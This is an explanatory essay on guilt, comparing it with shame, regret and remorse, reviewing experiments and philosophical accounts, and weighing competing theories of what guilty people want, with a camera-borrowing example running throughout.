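# How guilt changes moral behaviour: theories, evidence and machine models

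## What guilt is and what explaining its effects requires

Guilt is an unpleasant emotion that people feel about something they have done or failed to do, usually something that harmed another person or broke a standard they accept. For example, a woman borrows a friend's camera, carelessly knocks it off a café table and cracks the lens. She feels bad, tells her friend, offers to pay for a new lens, and takes more care the next time she borrows something. *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* lists breaking someone's valuable possession as a typical trigger of guilt, and repairing, confessing, explaining and apologising as the usual responses. Researchers have observed these responses even in toddlers.

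Guilt is common and mostly mild. Ent and Baumeister (2016), in *The Functions of Guilt*, cite a study that sampled people's experience during the day and found some guilt in about 13 per cent of waking time. It arises mainly among people who know each other well. In another study they describe, participants wrote more than 100 accounts of one person making another feel guilty, and only one account involved a stranger.

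### Guilt and its neighbours

Definitions of guilt differ in width. Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, count as guilt the awareness that one has caused or might cause harm or inequality to someone else, or has benefited or might benefit from it. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, are stricter: a guilty person judges herself responsible for something harmful. Responsibility in their sense requires that she caused the harm, and also that she either meant to cause it or could have prevented it. The borrower meant no damage, but she could have kept the camera in its case, and that is enough. (Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether she must also believe that she did wrong.)

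Shame is the emotion people most often confuse with guilt. The usual distinction is based on what the person condemns. Someone who feels guilty thinks "I did a bad thing", while someone who feels ashamed thinks "I am a bad person". Miceli and Castelfranchi object that people can feel guilty about being selfish or lazy, and can feel ashamed of one defect without condemning themselves as a whole. They propose that guilt concerns harmfulness and shame concerns inadequacy, meaning falling short of the person one would like to be. For example, a man with a tremor may feel ashamed of his unsteady hands even though he has hurt nobody and cannot steady them.

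The experimental evidence only partly fits this proposal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, varied how badly a participant's mistake hurt another person and how many other people shared responsibility for it. Severity of harm raised guilt more than shame (slopes of 0.74 and 0.23), which fits the view that guilt is about harmfulness. But responsibility raised shame more than guilt (0.93 against 0.57), which conflicts with Miceli and Castelfranchi's claim that ashamed people do not attend to responsibility at all. The design may explain this conflict, because participants carried the most responsibility when they alone had got a visual estimate wrong, which is also when they had most reason to feel incompetent.

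Some writers reject the distinction between guilt and shame. Brookes, in *Shame vs. Guilt*, argues that guilt is a kind of shame, partly because the way we act implicates the whole self. Miceli and Castelfranchi accept much of this premise, since they think guilt damages a person's moral picture of herself, but they deny that whatever involves the self must involve shame.

Regret applies to more situations than guilt does. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008), in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version the participant trips over the shoes and breaks a foot, and in the other the participant's mother does. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.32 when the participant was hurt and 7.76 when the mother was. Average regret was 6.28 and 7.16, a difference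 that was not statistically significant. So a woman who breaks her own camera will mainly feel regret. The difference is one of degree, though, because participants still reported considerable guilt when they imagined hurting only themselves.

Remorse is harder to define, and many psychologists use the word almost interchangeably with guilt. In the philosophical thesis *Remorse*, Fetterolf (2014) argues that remorse is distinctively moral because it focuses on the people whom the act directly affected. A borrower feels remorse in this sense if she keeps thinking of the wedding that her friend can no longer photograph. If she thinks mostly about having broken her promise to be careful, she may feel guilty but have little remorse.

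Embarrassment, unlike guilt, needs a real or imagined audience. According to Stewart and colleagues, embarrassment also passes sooner than guilt, and people take less responsibility for what caused it. For example, knocking over an empty chair is embarrassing when everyone in the café looks round, but nobody need feel guilty about it.

Unlike guilt, empathy doesn't depend on having done the harm. Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior*, use the psychologist Daniel Batson's notion of empathic concern, an emotion directed at another person in response to that person's need. Someone who had nothing to do with the accident can feel it on hearing about the camera, and may help pay for the lens. Helping is therefore poor evidence of guilt when the helper may simply feel sorry for the victim.

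These emotions occur together. Kedia and Hilton (2011), in *Hot as hell! The self-conscious nature of action regrets*, asked 77 students to compare something they regretted doing with something they regretted not doing. About 70 per cent said the regretted action had made them feel guilty, and about half said it had made them feel ashamed. An experimenter who asks people to relive a guilty episode is therefore likely to make them feel shame, remorse and anger at themselves too, and any of these could affect what they do next.

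### Felt guilt, anticipated guilt and guilt-proneness

The word "guilt" also covers three things that researchers measure. Felt guilt is the emotion a person has now about something she did or failed to do, such as what the borrower feels as she looks at the cracked lens. Anticipated guilt is the guilt a person expects to feel if she does something, such as handing the camera back without mentioning the crack. Guilt-proneness is a stable tendency to respond to one's own wrongdoing with guilt, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire.

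Felt guilt can be integral or incidental to the decision it affects. It is integral when the decision concerns the person or matter the guilt is about, as when the borrower decides how much to offer her friend. It is incidental when the decision is unrelated, as when she gives an unusually large sum to a street collector on the way home.

Findings about felt guilt do not transfer to anticipated guilt, because the two affect behaviour at different times. Before the act there is nothing to repair, so a study of anticipated guilt can show restraint but not apology or compensation. Anticipated guilt is also a forecast, which may sway a choice even if the person feels little at the time, and which may be wrong. In an unpublished study, Ent and Baumeister asked people how guilty they would feel if they missed their personal goals over the coming weeks, and found three weeks later that they had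 overestimated their guilt. The difference in timing also matters for theories of why guilt evolved. Guilt may have evolved because the prospect of it keeps people from cheating those they cooperate with. *An evolutionary account of guilt* sets out the objection that this leaves guilt after the act unexplained, since by then the deterrent has failed and the feeling itself can do considerable harm.

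Tests of guilt-proneness may not measure how guilty people feel. Ent and Baumeister describe guilt-prone people as feeling guilt more often and more intensely than others. But one widely used questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, scores people as guilt-prone largely for being inclined to make amends, and Miceli and Castelfranchi cite findings that its guilt scale has little or no relation to how guilty people feel. If high scorers then make amends in an experiment, the result may show only that people who say they make amends do so. Zhu and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on trait guilt paid more compensation. The correlation was 0.39 for the part of their questionnaire about judging one's own behaviour badly and 0.33 for the part about repair, but the second correlation may show only that people act as they say they do. Labels in the literature can also mislead,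 because many tests of guilt-proneness use hypothetical situations, which *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* notes are also often used to measure anticipated emotions.

### The steps from a broken camera to more careful conduct

A process model of guilt is a step-by-step account of how guilt arises, changes what a person wants, leads to action and ends. A complete model must cover seven steps.

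1. Event. Something happens that can give rise to guilt. The lens cracks. Omissions count too, such as forgetting to return the camera before the friend leaves on holiday.

2. Appraisal. The borrower judges how serious the harm is and how far she is responsible for it. Miceli and Castelfranchi allow that a first pang may need only the thought "I caused that", with the question of whether she could have prevented it coming afterwards. A model has to state how the two judgements combine: whether they add up, for example, or whether a complete lack of responsibility cancels even severe harm.

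3. Feeling. The emotion has a strength and a duration. The model must also specify what the feeling contributes beyond the appraisal, since a person could in principle judge that she owes her friend a lens and pay for it quite calmly.

4. Motive. She now wants something that she did not want before. Psychologists have proposed several candidates, from putting this particular harm right to getting rid of the bad feeling.

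5. Choice of action. One motive leaves many options open. She can pay, apologise, buy her friend dinner or do nothing. Guilty people also punish themselves, play down the damage or blame the victim, and a model that predicts only repair gets these cases wrong.

6. End of the feeling. Paying for the lens may end it. So may a change in the appraisal: if she learns that the table had a broken leg and would have tipped over at any touch, her guilt may go even though her elbow set it off. The model should say whether the wish to repair disappears along with the feeling.

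7. Lasting change in conduct. In one study that Ent and Baumeister report, 40 per cent of people who wrote about a time they had felt guilty said that they had learned a lesson, and just over 20 per cent said that they had changed their behaviour. These are people's own accounts of themselves, and nobody checked them against conduct. Ent and Baumeister suggest that the experience teaches a rule of the form "if I do this, I will feel guilty". In that case felt guilt on one occasion becomes anticipated guilt on the next.

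People do not always go through the steps once and in order. A borrower who tells herself that her friend should also have lent her a wrist strap has gone from the feeling back to the appraisal, and she may never offer money.

### Showing that guilt changes behaviour and showing how

To show that guilt changes behaviour, an experimenter makes some people feel guilty, leaves others alone, and compares what the two groups do. The procedure used to induce guilt is called the manipulation, and participants should be assigned to it at random. A manipulation check measures whether the procedure had its intended effect, usually through participants' own ratings. Showing how guilt changes behaviour also requires evidence about mediators, the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect.

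The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the two tasks differ. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and played a game with three other people in which all four had to estimate a number of dots. If any of them got it wrong, another person supposedly received an electric shock, and the participant then decided how much money to give that person. The other players were working with the experimenters, and the person receiving the shocks did not exist. The experimenters set the shock at one of four strengths and varied how many players had made the mistake. The manipulation checks succeeded, with participants' ratings of pain and of their own responsibility differing at every level. But participants rated their guilt only after the game, and higher ratings were associated with larger payments (a coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for shame).

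What the experimenters controlled was harm and responsibility. They did not control guilt, and their own best account of the payments contains no term for it. In that account the value *U* to the participant of paying *D* tokens is

*U*(*D*) = −|*κ* × *H*/*W* + *η* − *D*|

where *H* is the level of harm, *W* is the number of people who made the mistake, *κ* measures how strongly the participant responds to her share of the harm, and *η* is an amount she would pay regardless. The value is highest when *D* equals *κ* × *H*/*W* + *η*. With *κ* and *η* both at 1, a shock of level 4 and two people at fault, she pays 3 tokens. The formula predicted 31 per cent of the actual decisions, where guessing would have got 9 per cent. Guilt may well be what makes people pay in this pattern, as Zhu and colleagues believe. But a participant who coolly reckoned that a worse shock deserved more money would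 pay in the same pattern.

Researchers often try to close this gap with a statistical mediation analysis. They estimate how much the manipulation raises the supposed mediator (*a*) and how much the outcome rises with the mediator when the manipulation is held constant (*b*). They then treat the product *ab* as the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. Random assignment protects the estimate of *a* from confounding, but not the estimate of *b*, because participants were not randomly assigned their levels of guilt.

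A small invented example makes the trouble plain. Suppose that damage of severity *X* raises guilt by *aX* and, quite separately, raises payment by *cX*. Suppose also that conscientious people feel guiltier and pay more, so that a personal quantity *U* adds to both:

guilt = *aX* + *U*

payment = *cX* + *U*

Guilt has no effect on payment here, but substituting *U* = guilt − *aX* into the second line gives payment = guilt + (*c* − *a*)*X*. In the analysis, each extra point of guilt will therefore appear to add one unit of payment. If *c* equals *a*, guilt will appear to carry the entire effect of the damage. A larger sample will make these estimates more precise but won't correct them. Timing can also mislead, because people who rate their guilt after paying may partly infer it from what they paid.

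Interfering with the supposed step gives stronger evidence. An experimenter might give some guilty people another way to relieve their guilt before they have the chance to pay for the damage. If they then pay no more than people who never felt guilty, the feeling probably affects payment. If they pay as much as guilty people who were given no such relief, relieving guilt cannot be their whole motive. The experiment is still not conclusive, because whatever relieves their guilt may also persuade them that the damage was slight. The evidence is more convincing when several interventions with different side effects give the same result, and when rival accounts would have predicted a different one.

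Such evidence is scarce for most of the seven steps. Researchers know a fair amount about which events make people feel guilty and what guilty people tend to do. They know much less about what happens in between, what ends the feeling, and whether it leaves any lasting change. Zhu and colleagues call the passage from guilt to social behaviour "insufficiently understood". Several accounts of the middle steps fit the same apologies and payments, so observing more of this behaviour will not show which account is correct. This is a practical obstacle to building guilt into a machine, because a program needs a definite rule at every step, including those for which psychologists have no tested rule.

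## Whether guilt is a moral motive

Guilt might be a moral motive because people feel it only about what they take to be their own moral failures, or because it moves them to put those failures right in a morally good way. The online essay *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* distinguishes these two claims and rejects both. Most philosophers who write about guilt accept the first claim, but several who study virtue doubt the second.

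### Guilt as a sense of having done wrong

On the standard philosophical account, a person who feels guilty sees herself as having done something morally wrong. Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, finds versions of this account in John Rawls, Martha Nussbaum and several others, who mostly treat it as too obvious to need defending.

The account depends on a more general view that to feel an emotion is to see its object in a certain way. Someone who fears a snake sees it as dangerous. Philosophers call her fear fitting if the snake really is dangerous and unfitting if it isn't. On this view, guilt is fitting only if the person has done wrong. Whether she deserves to suffer from it and whether it does her any good are separate questions.

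People can feel guilty about something they don't, on reflection, believe was wrong. Zhao imagines a man who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish home, no longer thinks there is anything wrong with eating pork, and still feels guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich. Defenders of the received account can say that eating pork still strikes him as wrong, much as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after he has measured both. Ingram (2018), in *Deontic Moral Experience*, follows the philosopher Gabriele Taylor in treating such cases as support for the account. People feel guilty about skipping church or flipping a light switch on the Sabbath, sometimes without thinking that they have hurt anyone. Ingram argues that in all these cases the act strikes the person as forbidden. Such cases are hard for Miceli and Castelfranchi to explain, because they tie guilt to harmfulness.

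### Accidents, survivors and reproaches

When Darin Strauss was eighteen, a classmate's bicycle swerved across two lanes of traffic in front of his car, and the collision killed her. The police found that he was driving at a safe speed and was not at fault. He did not blame himself either, yet he felt guilty for decades.

Zhao adds three more cases. In one, made famous by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a truck driver, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. Another is Elvis Presley, who told a friend he thought he had caused the death of his stillborn twin by absorbing more than his share of nutrients in the womb. The last is a man whose car flipped on an icy bridge. A firefighter fell to his death while trying to reach him, and the man felt guilty as soon as he heard.

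A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. The drivers could not have foreseen the deaths, Elvis did nothing freely before he was born, and the man in the wreck was waiting for help. Each of them could still think that someone had died because of him. Zhao concludes that some people feel guilty about outcomes they believe they caused but were not morally responsible for, which the received account rules out.

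People can feel survivor guilt without having caused any harm. Someone who survives a crash that killed the other passengers may feel guilty just for having been luckier. Meriste (2025), in *The Emotion of Guilt*, groups such cases under unfair benefits and places comparative injustice at their core, because the survivor has fared better than others without deserving to.

People can also feel guilty because someone reproaches them unfairly. In an example from *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?*, a person forgets to pass on an unimportant phone message, and his friend is furious and refuses to meet at the weekend. The forgetful person still thinks it was no big deal, but he feels bad and considers apologising and buying the next round of drinks. According to the essay, this is because he sees his lapse as substandard from the friend's point of view. The example is weaker evidence against the received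 account than the accidents are, because he did forget, and his friend's anger may make him half suspect that he did wrong. He may also just be afraid of losing the friend.

### Can the received account explain these cases?

Its defenders can deny that the feeling is guilt, or argue that the person does, at some level, believe he has done wrong.

Those who deny that this feeling is guilt usually call it agent-regret, Williams's term for what someone feels after causing something bad, whether or not they were at fault. Zhao has three objections. First, agent-regret cannot cover Elvis and the man in the wreck, because they exercised no agency. Second, agent-regret feels the same as guilt and prompts the same wish to compensate. The truck driver, for example, may want to offer the parents something. Third, people who have killed someone in a blameless accident often call their feeling guilt.

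Meriste notes that guilt has no marked bodily signs, such as the racing heart of fear, and doubts that it could be studied without trusting people's reports. But trusting those reports also raises a problem for Zhao, who holds that people do not feel guilty about harm that is bad only for themselves. When Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked people to imagine breaking their own foot, their average guilt rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Either Zhao is wrong about harm to oneself, or people use the word "guilt" more loosely than his argument allows.

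The other defence is that the truck driver may not be sure he was blameless. He may wonder whether he could have braked sooner, and the philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks a decent person would look for grounds for self-reproach before declaring himself innocent. This is plausible for drivers but not for Elvis, who was a foetus at the time and could not have acted wrongly.

A defender can also say that the driver knows he is blameless but can't help seeing himself as blameworthy, as with the Cuban sandwich. Zhao replies that illusions of this kind come from mental shortcuts that usually work. For example, people misjudge sizes in a distorted room because they assume that rooms that look rectangular are rectangular, and nearly all are. The corresponding shortcut for guilt would be "if I caused it, I am to blame". Zhao thinks this is false too often for anyone to rely on it.

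This reply is weaker than the others, for a reason Zhao gives in a footnote. An unreliable shortcut can still be worth having if it prevents serious mistakes. People flinch at garden hoses because failing to notice a real snake could kill them. Guilt may work the same way, since making a needless apology is less harmful than losing a friend through wrongly feeling innocent. The received account can therefore survive, provided its defenders accept that Strauss was under an illusion for decades.

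Some people in his position would reject that description. A woman who killed a motorcyclist after a gleam of light blinded her told *The New Yorker* that she grew impatient with friends who said it was not her fault. She agreed that it was an accident, but she was troubled by the fact that she had taken a man's life.

Zhao proposes that a guilty person sees some part of herself as implicated in something bad. Which parts count depends on what she identifies with, meaning what is central to how she thinks of herself. Everyone who feels guilt about wrongdoing identifies with her will. Many people also identify with their agency, which includes what they do by accident, and some with their mere causal presence in the world. Suppose a stranger jostles the borrower and she drops the camera. She will feel guilty if she identifies with everything she does, but not if she identifies only with what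 she decides. The strength of her guilt depends on how strongly she identifies with the capacity involved, how deeply she takes it to be implicated, and how bad she thinks the outcome is.

Zhao's proposal explains why some blameless drivers feel guilty and others do not. But the explanation is circular unless there is a way to tell what people identify with that doesn't depend on whether they feel guilty, and Zhao doesn't offer one. He also admits that his extension to survivor guilt, on which survivors identify with their capacity to stand in relations to other people, is only a sketch.

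Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, had already argued that people can feel guilty without believing that they are guilty, and applied this view to unavoidable car accidents, survivors and collective guilt. Ingram defends the received view in a more modest form. He does not deny that there are other forms of guilt, and claims only that one recognisable kind includes the belief that one has transgressed. This claim is hard to dispute, but it no longer covers all guilt.

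A process model therefore cannot set guilt to zero whenever a person believes she was not at fault, because a causal link to severe harm is enough to make some people feel guilty. Whether they were at fault also affects what they can do about their guilt. David Peters, a priest who has written about killing a motorcyclist in a road accident, recalled that he could not take his guilt to confession, because nobody regarded the accident as a sin.

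### What guilt adds to moral conduct

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argues that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to accept that it makes sense for whoever did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. He also thinks that the two emotions work as a pair. If a borrower who has wronged her friend shows that she feels guilty, the friend's anger is likely to subside and they can go on lending each other things. Gibbard cannot also accept the received account, on which guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, because guilt and wrongness would then each be explained in terms of the other. He therefore has to identify guilt in some other way, for instance by its causes and its effects on angry people.

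In their chapter "Moral Emotions" (2010), Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols give guilt and anger a central place in moral life. They connect guilt chiefly with harm to people one cares about and with the urge to make amends. Prinz goes further in his own theory, holding that moral judgements consist partly of emotional responses. On this view, a woman who sincerely judges that it is wrong to hide the crack is already disposed to feel guilty if she hides it, so the judgement itself gives her a motive. The philosopher Morton objects that Prinz makes moral questions "almost a matter of taste".

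Patricia Greenspan explains in more detail than either theory what the unpleasantness of guilt contributes. In her view, an emotion combines an evaluation with comfort or discomfort. The borrower's guilt includes the thought that she owes her friend a lens, and that thought is one reason to pay. Her discomfort at the thought is a further reason, because it is bad for her to remain in that state. Other considerations may outweigh this second reason.

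Discomfort can tip a decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose the borrower will have to pay £200 for the lens if she owns up. If she says nothing, she will lose a friendship that she values at £300, but not until next month, and she counts next month's losses at half their value. The loss from silence then seems to her to be only £150, so she keeps quiet. If keeping quiet also makes her feel bad now, and she would pay £60 to avoid that feeling, the loss rises to £210 and she owns up. Greenspan, like the economist Robert Frank, thinks that emotions can correct in this way for people's tendency to give too much weight to the present. It helps that people have only partial control over their emotions. If the borrower could switch off her guilt at will, she could do so whenever she faced having to pay.

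The same mechanism can work before the act, when she imagines hiding the crack and feels a pang. Greenspan also gives guilt a role in a person's character over a lifetime. In *Guilt and Virtue* (1994), she argues that guilt makes room for an imperfect kind of virtue, which people can still achieve after serious moral lapses.

### The argument that guilty helpers want relief

If the borrower pays in order to end her discomfort, she seems to be looking after herself. The argument that acting from guilt is not acting well makes this suspicion precise:

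1. A person who helps out of guilt ultimately wants to stop feeling guilty.

2. A person who ultimately wants to stop feeling guilty treats the victim's good as a means to her own relief.

3. A person who helps acts well only if she ultimately wants the good of the person she helps.

4. Therefore a person who helps out of guilt does not act well.

Wanting something ultimately means wanting it for its own sake, not as a way to get something else. The conclusion is about the helper's motive, so paying for the lens may still be the right thing to do.

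The philosopher Christian Miller defends much of this argument in his 2013 work on moral character, which Herdt discusses at length in *The Role of Guilt in the Development of Virtue*. Miller considers four desires that might lead guilty people to help and concludes that the leading explanation is a desire to reduce their guilt. He adds that these people would be much less likely to help if they did not feel guilty, whereas a compassionate person does not need to feel guilty in order to help. He takes this as evidence that most people lack the virtue of compassion.

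People help less when they do not feel guilty, but this does not show that guilty people help for their own sake. The borrower would not have paid for the crack if she had never noticed it, yet she did not pay for the sake of noticing it. Guilt may likewise lead her to pay by drawing her attention to her friend's loss. Miller needs direct evidence about what guilty people want.

*Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* offers some support for the first premise with an example. A man promises to check on a friend's flat, stops checking, and learns that a leak has ruined both it and the flat below. He feels bad, then gets angry, telling himself that he can't control the pipes and that his friend is far from perfect. This reaction makes sense if guilty people want to be rid of their guilt, because either an apology or an excuse may end it. It would be puzzling if they wanted only to repair the damage. But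 the example shows only that some guilty people choose relief over repair. Similarly, a man may stay away from the hospital because he can't bear to see his brother ill, but it doesn't follow that when he does visit, he does so for his own comfort.

The third premise is an ethical claim. It is plausible for someone who stops to help a stranger, but less so for the borrower, who broke the lens and may pay for it simply because she owes the money. That motive is neither self-interested nor especially compassionate, but it seems a good one.

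Miller would not count an act as virtuous if the person's ultimate concern was to satisfy an impersonal requirement, such as repairing past wrongs in general. Herdt replies, drawing on Rosalind Hursthouse, that "because it was the right thing to do" is often shorthand for a more particular reason, such as "because I had promised". Herdt adds that responding to what others can justly demand of us is a way of caring about them. She also points out that altruism can lead people astray, a warning that applies to anyone who makes amends at a third party's expense.

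Herdt thinks that a perfectly virtuous person would never have reason to feel guilty. Greenspan disagrees because even such a person may face a dilemma in which every option wrongs someone, and virtue would then seem to require guilt.

The most direct reply to the argument is that guilt expresses concern for the victim. The borrower feels bad because her friend matters to her, and the cracked lens would trouble her much less if she did not care about him or her. Paying for it will make her feel better, but that does not make feeling better her aim. A father who sits up all night with his sick daughter is relieved when her fever breaks, but no one would think he stayed up to feel that relief. Greenspan makes the related point that a person feeling an emotion normally attends to what the emotion is about, not to her own state.

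This reply targets the first premise, the only one that makes a psychological claim about guilty people. The second premise defines what it is to have relief as an ultimate aim, and the third sets a moral standard. Philosophers can dispute the last two without experiments, but they cannot settle by reflection what guilty people want. Reflection on the concept of guilt shows at most that guilt can express concern, not how often a guilty person acts on that concern or whether she would still act on it if relief were easier to get.

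Herdt accepts that some guilty people help only to feel relief, but argues that guilt can also lead people to help for the victim's sake. Going over what she did leads a guilty person to think about the harm. She imagines how the victim feels, comes to share some of that feeling, and then wants to help the victim. In *Empathy as the Only Hope for the Virtue of Compassion*, Miller argues that people have little hope of becoming compassionate without empathy. If Herdt is right, guilt may foster compassion even by Miller's standards.

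Herdt supports the early steps with evidence that guilt correlates with concern for others, and shame with brooding on oneself. The link between guilt and concern would also appear if empathic people were quicker to feel guilty.

For the last step Herdt relies on 31 experiments by Daniel Batson and his colleagues, which tried to separate concern for a suffering person from several selfish motives. When participants could easily walk away, those who had reported mainly distress tended to leave, while those who had reported sympathy or compassion still tended to help. The sympathetic participants also helped when nobody would know whether they had. They felt bad even when their help failed through no fault of their own, which would not be expected if they had only wanted to avoid blaming themselves. In some of the studies the experimenters told participants either to imagine how the sufferer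 felt or to listen with detachment, rather than relying on participants' reports of their own feelings.

These experiments give good reason to think that empathy can produce a desire for another person's good. They do not show that guilt does, because Batson's participants had not caused the need they were responding to. A researcher cannot simply repeat the design with guilty people, because leaving spares a bystander the sight of suffering, but a woman who has broken her friend's camera still feels guilty after she leaves the room. A test of the first premise has to relieve her guilt by some means other than repairing the camera.

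## Competing accounts of what a guilty person wants

When the borrower pays for the lens, she might want relief. She might also want her friend to have a working camera again, to keep the friendship, or to think of herself as a decent person. Psychologists and philosophers have defended each of these as the motive, which is the fourth step in a process model. Paying would satisfy nearly all of these desires at once, so telling them apart requires asking what starts each motive, what satisfies it, and what observations would count against it.

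### Four desires

Miller wrote two early papers on the question, *Guilt and Helping* (2010) and an expanded version from 2011 (Miller, 2026). He distinguishes four desires that guilt might produce, and Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues describe each of them.

A guilty person may want to repair the specific wrong. Suppose someone borrows a friend's lens and cracks it. Her desire to repair the wrong starts when she judges that her own carelessness caused the damage, and it ends when her friend has a sound lens again. It gives her no reason to help anyone else. If guilty people who cannot repair the harm become unusually helpful to strangers, something else must be motivating them.

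The description leaves open whether the borrower wants the lens repaired or wants to repair it herself. Herdt describes how Batson separated two similar wishes in people who felt empathy for someone in trouble. If the trouble ends before they can help, people who wanted the satisfaction of helping should be disappointed, while people who cared about the sufferer should be glad. Batson's results for highly empathic people fitted the second pattern. The same test would work with the camera. Suppose an insurer replaces the lens before the borrower gets to the bank. If she is content, she wanted her friend to have a lens, but if she still feels that she must do something, she wanted more than that.

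She may instead want to make up for wrongdoing as such. On this account, she cares that she has fallen short of her moral standards and ought to put something right in return. She could do that by helping someone other than her friend, so a morning's work at a food bank might do as well as a new lens. It would count against this account if guilty people were eager to compensate their victims but no more willing than anyone else to help a stranger. Nobody has yet worked out how much good makes up for a given wrong, so the account fits both a guilty person who does one good deed and one who does ten.

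Scaffidi Abbate and colleagues define the desire to improve one's standing to include a person's moral purity, worth and virtue, her social image, her attachments to other people and her position in the community. The desire starts when the borrower thinks she has lost standing in her own eyes or someone else's, and it ends when she has regained it by any means. This definition is so broad that almost any behaviour fits it, since paying in front of witnesses can be explained as a desire for a good reputation and paying in secret as a desire for self-respect. A fair test has to specify in advance which kind of standing is at issue, restore it by some means other than amends, and see whether she loses interest in paying.

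Herdt's account of Martin Luther shows how hard this desire can be to satisfy. As a monk, Luther thought his conduct irreproachable, yet he felt he was a sinner before God. Confession gave him no peace because he always feared he had overlooked a sin. Repairing any particular wrong would not have helped, because he was troubled by his standing with God. Herdt classes this as shame, so guilty people who do seem concerned with their standing may be acting on shame that came with the guilt.

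The remaining desire is to be rid of the guilty feeling. Anything that ends the feeling satisfies this desire, including an excuse, a distraction or a drink, so helping is just one remedy among several. This account would be hard to defend if people went on making amends at the same rate after their guilt had gone, or if they paid for a lens when they knew of a cheaper way to feel better.

For decades, the favourite explanation for why people become more helpful after harming someone has been that they want relief from guilt. Chilenski (1978) reviewed the research in *Ameliorative Helping and the Transgression-Compliance Phenomenon* and found that researchers cited this explanation more often than any other, but that there was little direct evidence for it. Miller still treated it as the leading model thirty-five years later.

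In 1973 the psychologists Cialdini, Darby and Vincent proposed a broader version, called negative state relief, in which people in any kind of bad mood may help others because helping cheers them up. *Emotion and prosocial behavior* traces the proposal to results that guilt alone could not explain. In some experiments, people who merely felt sorry for a victim helped as much as those who felt guilty. If the broader version is right, the borrower should be just as helpful after failing an exam, and a box of chocolates should make her less helpful. Carlson and a different Miller later pooled many studies and found that guilt was related to helping but sadness was not, which counts against the broad version but not the narrow one.

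All four accounts assume that a person does something because she wants a certain result and believes the act will bring it about. A reviewer of Miller's 2013 book *Moral Character* objects that this view is highly contested. The objection has some force for quick reactions. A borrower who blurts out "I'm so sorry" as the camera hits the floor may not be pursuing any goal, and if she isn't, it is pointless to ask which of the four goals she had. The objection has less force for a payment she thinks over for a week.

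### The friendship and the balance between friends

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton argued in 1994 that guilt arises when something threatens a bond between people, and that it leads them to protect that bond. Ent and Baumeister restate the account and extend it to threats that are nobody's fault. People often feel guilty about turning down a friend's romantic advances, or about keeping a job when colleagues have lost theirs. They have done nothing wrong, but the friend or colleagues may well resent them. The account therefore explains better than Miller's first two desires why people can feel guilty when they don't think they did wrong.

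Some evidence about when guilt occurs fits the account. In the study that sampled people's feelings during the day, participants reported some guilt close to 40 per cent of the time when they were thinking about themselves in relation to other people. They were no more likely to feel guilty in company than alone. Guilt thus seems to come from thinking about a relationship, whether or not the other person is present.

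On this account, the borrower wants her friend's trust and affection back. Money is a means to that, and an evening spent listening to her friend's troubles might work better. The account would be less plausible if people were just as ready to compensate someone they would never meet again, or if they kept making amends to a friend who had already forgiven them completely. Guilt towards strangers is also hard to explain on this account. The truck driver who kills a child he has never met has no bond with the child to protect, though he may worry about what his own friends and neighbours will think of him.

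However, the relationship account is mainly about what guilt is for, and a feeling can serve a purpose that the person feeling it never thinks about. Hungry people eat because they want food, and eating keeps them alive whether or not they think about survival. Ent and Baumeister write that people try to reduce guilt because it is unpleasant, which leads them either to make amends or to blame the victim. They are describing a desire for relief that usually happens to be good for friendships. Their relationship account competes with the relief account only if guilty people also want the friendship restored for its own sake.

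One of their findings bears on that stronger claim. More than a third of the people who wrote about being made to feel guilty mentioned some resentment at it, but only 2 per cent of those who had made someone else feel guilty noticed any. We would expect resentment from a person who mainly wants an unpleasant feeling to stop, but this is weak evidence because people can resent a friend and still badly want to keep the friendship.

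Equity theory, which the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues developed, puts fairness where the relationship account puts attachment. People consider a relationship fair when both sides get out of it in proportion to what they put in. In its simplest form the condition is

*O*₁/*I*₁ = *O*₂/*I*₂

where *O* stands for what each person gets (the outcome) and *I* for what each contributes (the input). Imbalance distresses people, including the one who comes off better, and they try to remove it.

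Suppose the two friends contribute equally, so that a fair outcome is an equal one. The formula then implies that a borrower who wants only an equal balance should offer half the price of the lens. The crack leaves the friend £200 worse off and the borrower no worse off. If the borrower pays *x*, she is down by *x* and her friend is down by 200 − *x*, and the two losses are equal when *x* is £100. A borrower who wants to repair the specific wrong should instead offer the full £200. A defender of equity theory can raise the figure to £200 by treating her carelessness as a poor contribution that entitles her to a worse outcome. But then the theory gives no definite sum until someone decides how much weight to give carelessness, and a researcher who decides after seeing the payments can make any sum look equitable.

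A person can have an equity motive without having harmed anyone. If two friends do the same work and the employer pays one of them double, the luckier one may feel guilty and want to share the money. The relationship account also predicts this, because the other friend may become resentful. The two accounts make different predictions when the other friend will never find out about the extra pay, because the imbalance remains but the friendship isn't threatened. If people felt no guilt and shared nothing in such a case, that would be evidence against equity theory.

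The borrower can also restore the balance in her head. She may decide that her friend has always got more out of the friendship, or that the damage was trivial. Ent and Baumeister describe a study in which the same people wrote about wronging someone and about being wronged. They tended to present the episode as isolated, understandable and partly due to circumstances when they were the wrongdoer, but not when they were the victim. Excuses like these would both restore a sense of fairness and relieve guilt, so they do not favour either account.

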